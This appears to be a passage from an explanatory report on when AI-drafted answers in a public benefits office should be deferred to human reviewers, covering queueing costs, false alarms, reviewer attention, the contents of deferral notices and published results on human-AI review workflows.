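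A reviewer with a separate source can catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of machine-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking notes of their own consultations can draw on their memory of what happened, which the software lacks. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. For example, a draft at the office could leave out the exception for claimants who were in hospital.

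Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) describes a chatbot for caseworkers that shows citations its language model cannot alter, so staff can compare the summary with its source. This helps with type B errors, but for type C the link leads back to the old page. Reviewers then need a source the assistant doesn't search, such as the regulations themselves or the policy team's list of recent changes.

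### Deferred drafts wait in a queue

The office can review 200 cases a day, or 25 an hour over eight hours. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and the whole team treated as one reviewer, the average time from deferral to a finished review is 1/(25 − a) hours, where a is the number of deferrals per hour. Increasing deferrals by a fifth, from 20 to 24 an hour, makes a claimant's average wait five times as long, from 12 minutes to an hour.

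Each deferral also delays the drafts behind it. Suppose an hour's wait counts as a loss of 1, on the scale where a review counts as 5 and a wrong answer as 100. A draft that joins a queue of 50 waits two hours. If reviewers stay busy for the rest of the day and 150 more drafts arrive, the extra review delays each of those by 2.4 minutes, or six hours in total. The eight hours of waiting add 8 to the loss from the review itself, so the risk of error at which deferral becomes worthwhile rises from 8% to 16%.

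*Due Process on Hold* (2026) applies queueing theory to SNAP offices and treats AI as a possible way to shorten service times. Offices shouldn't assume that it will, because in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for a gate with a queue. In each round, a question arrives and the system counts how many of 20 sampled answers agree with the draft. It then either releases the draft or adds it to a queue for experts. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for releasing a wrong answer, 0.25 for deferring, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

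The best rule has the same form as the office's cost rule, but the cost of a deferral is now the fee of 0.25 plus the expected future cost of making the queue longer. In the last round, with b questions waiting, this cost works out as

0.25 + 0.03 × (b + 1 − 0.35)/0.35.

A draft therefore needs a risk above 31% to join an empty queue, above 56% if three questions are waiting and above 91% if seven are. In earlier rounds the cut-off is never below 31%. Once the queue is full, the office sends every draft, however high its risk. An office could instead tell claimants that the answer will be late, but the model doesn't include this option.

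The system also has to learn how accurate drafts are at each level of agreement, and it learns this only from the drafts it defers. If the first few reviews make a level look more accurate than it is, the system starts releasing all drafts at that level, so no further reviews correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by setting its estimate for a level with few reviews below the accuracy observed so far.

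The tests used two small Qwen models on two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions, and measured how much more each method cost than the best possible rule. A faster-learning variant of KL-PBD had the lowest excess cost in all six combinations of model and question set. A rule that treated agreement among a model's answers as reliable did well on the maths problems, but its excess cost on the medical questions was 20 to 65 times as high as the variant's. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Rules that ignored the review queue generally did much worse when reviews were slow, but ignoring it made little difference when experts finished each review before the next question arrived.

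The model treats the experts as always right, so it overestimates the value of deferral. If reviewers anchor on wrong drafts and approve them, the system also counts those drafts as correct and starts to release more like them. To notice this, the office would need random audits by someone who hasn't seen the draft.

### False alarms and attention

False alarms lengthen the queue and lead reviewers to expect correct drafts. In the example with three triggers, only 7% of the drafts flagged by the citation check alone were wrong. A reviewer who approved all of those unread would be right 93% of the time and would get little feedback about the errors.

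The same habit appears in other fields. Clinicians override many of the drug-safety alerts their software raises, and people searching images miss rare targets more often than common ones. People reviewing text probably show the same tendencies, but not to the same degree. An alert interrupts a clinician's other work, whereas reading the draft is the reviewer's job, and a wrong deadline can't be spotted at a glance like an object in an image.

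Measurements on text are scarce, but the caseworker experiment provides some tentative evidence. Almost 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, although they were not significantly less accurate than the others. Caseworkers were more likely to agree with the chatbot the more often they had already done so, and their rate of agreement did not adjust to the chatbot's quality. A long run of correct drafts could have a similar effect on the office's reviewers.

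The office can measure how often reviewers approve wrong drafts by putting known wrong drafts into the review queue and blocking them from reaching claimants. If reviewers approve 5 of 20, the estimated approval rate is 25%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Sorting the results by trigger would show which triggers reviewers have stopped taking seriously. The office may need to drop those triggers or use them only in the ranking.

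### What a deferral notice should contain

Reviewers find it hard to respond consistently to a request as broad as "Please check this answer." *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) had five experts rank long AI-written research reports by overall quality. Each comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts agreed only 55% of the time. The paper concludes that reviewers need a separate question about each particular quality to judge it reliably. The office's answers are much shorter, but a narrow question should still save reviewers time and make their decisions easier to compare.

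The notice should therefore include the trigger that caused the deferral, the passage concerned and a question whose answer would settle the doubt. The question depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | What the reviewer sees | Question to settle | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low retrieval score | The claimant's question and the closest passages | Does any current rule answer this, and where is it? | The draft, which probably has no evidence behind it |
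| Split vote | The passage and the competing answers, in random order | Which answer applies to this claimant, and which sentence says so? | The vote counts and the models' arguments |
| Failed quotation check | The draft's quotation beside the nearest matching text | Does the difference change what the claimant should do? | Any verdict from a model |

When the retrieval score is low, the notice should state that the search may have failed. Otherwise, a reviewer may take "no passage found" to mean that the claimant has no right to appeal, much as the clinicians in Jabbour's study may have taken silence as a sign that a disease was absent.

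Showing reviewers the best case for each answer may not help them settle a split vote. Jain and colleagues gave people two full arguments for opposite verdicts. The arguments didn't mislead them but didn't help them either, and they did significantly worse than people who saw only search results and quotations.

A narrow question can also draw a reviewer's attention away from the real error. In the earlier draft about a letter dated 3 September, the citation check flagged a sentence that was probably true, while the deadline was wrong. A reviewer who resolved only the flagged issue would have added a citation and released the draft with the wrong deadline. Each notice should therefore also include a request to look up the one figure or decision that would do the most harm if wrong.

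### Measured results from review workflows

Published results for complete workflows are hard to compare because the studies use different definitions of a right answer, and only some had people review the deferred cases.

In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had four language models rate the clarifying questions that a search engine offers for ambiguous queries. They sent a rating to a person if the models' average stated confidence was low or their confidence levels differed too much. This cut human effort by 45% on one rating task and by 24% to 30% on four others.

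Tavakoli and Zamani simulated review by replacing each flagged rating with the majority rating of crowd workers, instead of having people review the flagged cases. The crowd's rating also counted as the right answer, so the simulated reviewers were always right. On the task with the 45% saving, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings differed from the crowd's. These must all have come from the roughly 465 ratings that the models settled alone, so about half of those were wrong. Most of the wrong ratings were off by only one point on a five-point scale, which may be acceptable for rating search results but would not be for appeal deadlines.

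In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a system to predict what doctors at two Ugandan centres would prescribe to children with epilepsy. It matched the prescription in 70% of cases at one centre and 75% at the other. In the half of cases where it was most confident, it matched 90% and 95%. This implies that it matched only about 50% and 55% of the other half, which it deferred, so its confidence separated easy cases from hard ones well.

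Rajesh and colleagues worked from past records, and no specialist reviewed the deferred cases. They treated the doctor's prescription as the correct answer, though it may reflect cost and which drugs were in stock as well as what was best for the child. They say a clinic would have to set its deferral threshold in advance and have a clear process for reviewing deferred cases.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, people did judge the deferred cases, and the truth came from careful human labels.

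| Study | Share deferred | Source of truth | Who settled deferred cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavakoli and Zamani | 55% to 76% | Majority of crowd workers | Nobody: copied from the truth | 24% to 45% less human effort |
| Rajesh and colleagues | 50% | Treating doctor's prescription | Nobody | 90% and 95% agreement on the rest |
| Jain and colleagues | 15% | Careful human labels | Several people per case, by majority vote | 87.7% right without people, 89.3% with them, 91.3% if they also saw quotations |

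The gain of 3.6 points required several people to judge each deferred sentence. With quotations, individuals were right about 75% of the time on these sentences, while their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. An office with one reviewer per draft should expect a smaller gain.

Deferring questions to reviewers may not produce even a small gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected judgements from more than 420 people and used calibrated confidence to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. This improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even always choosing the right answer when either had it could not have gained more than 8.9 points. Before the office hires more reviewers, it should have some of its current ones answer a sample of deferred questions without seeing the AI's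 drafts, and count how often they are right where the draft is wrong.
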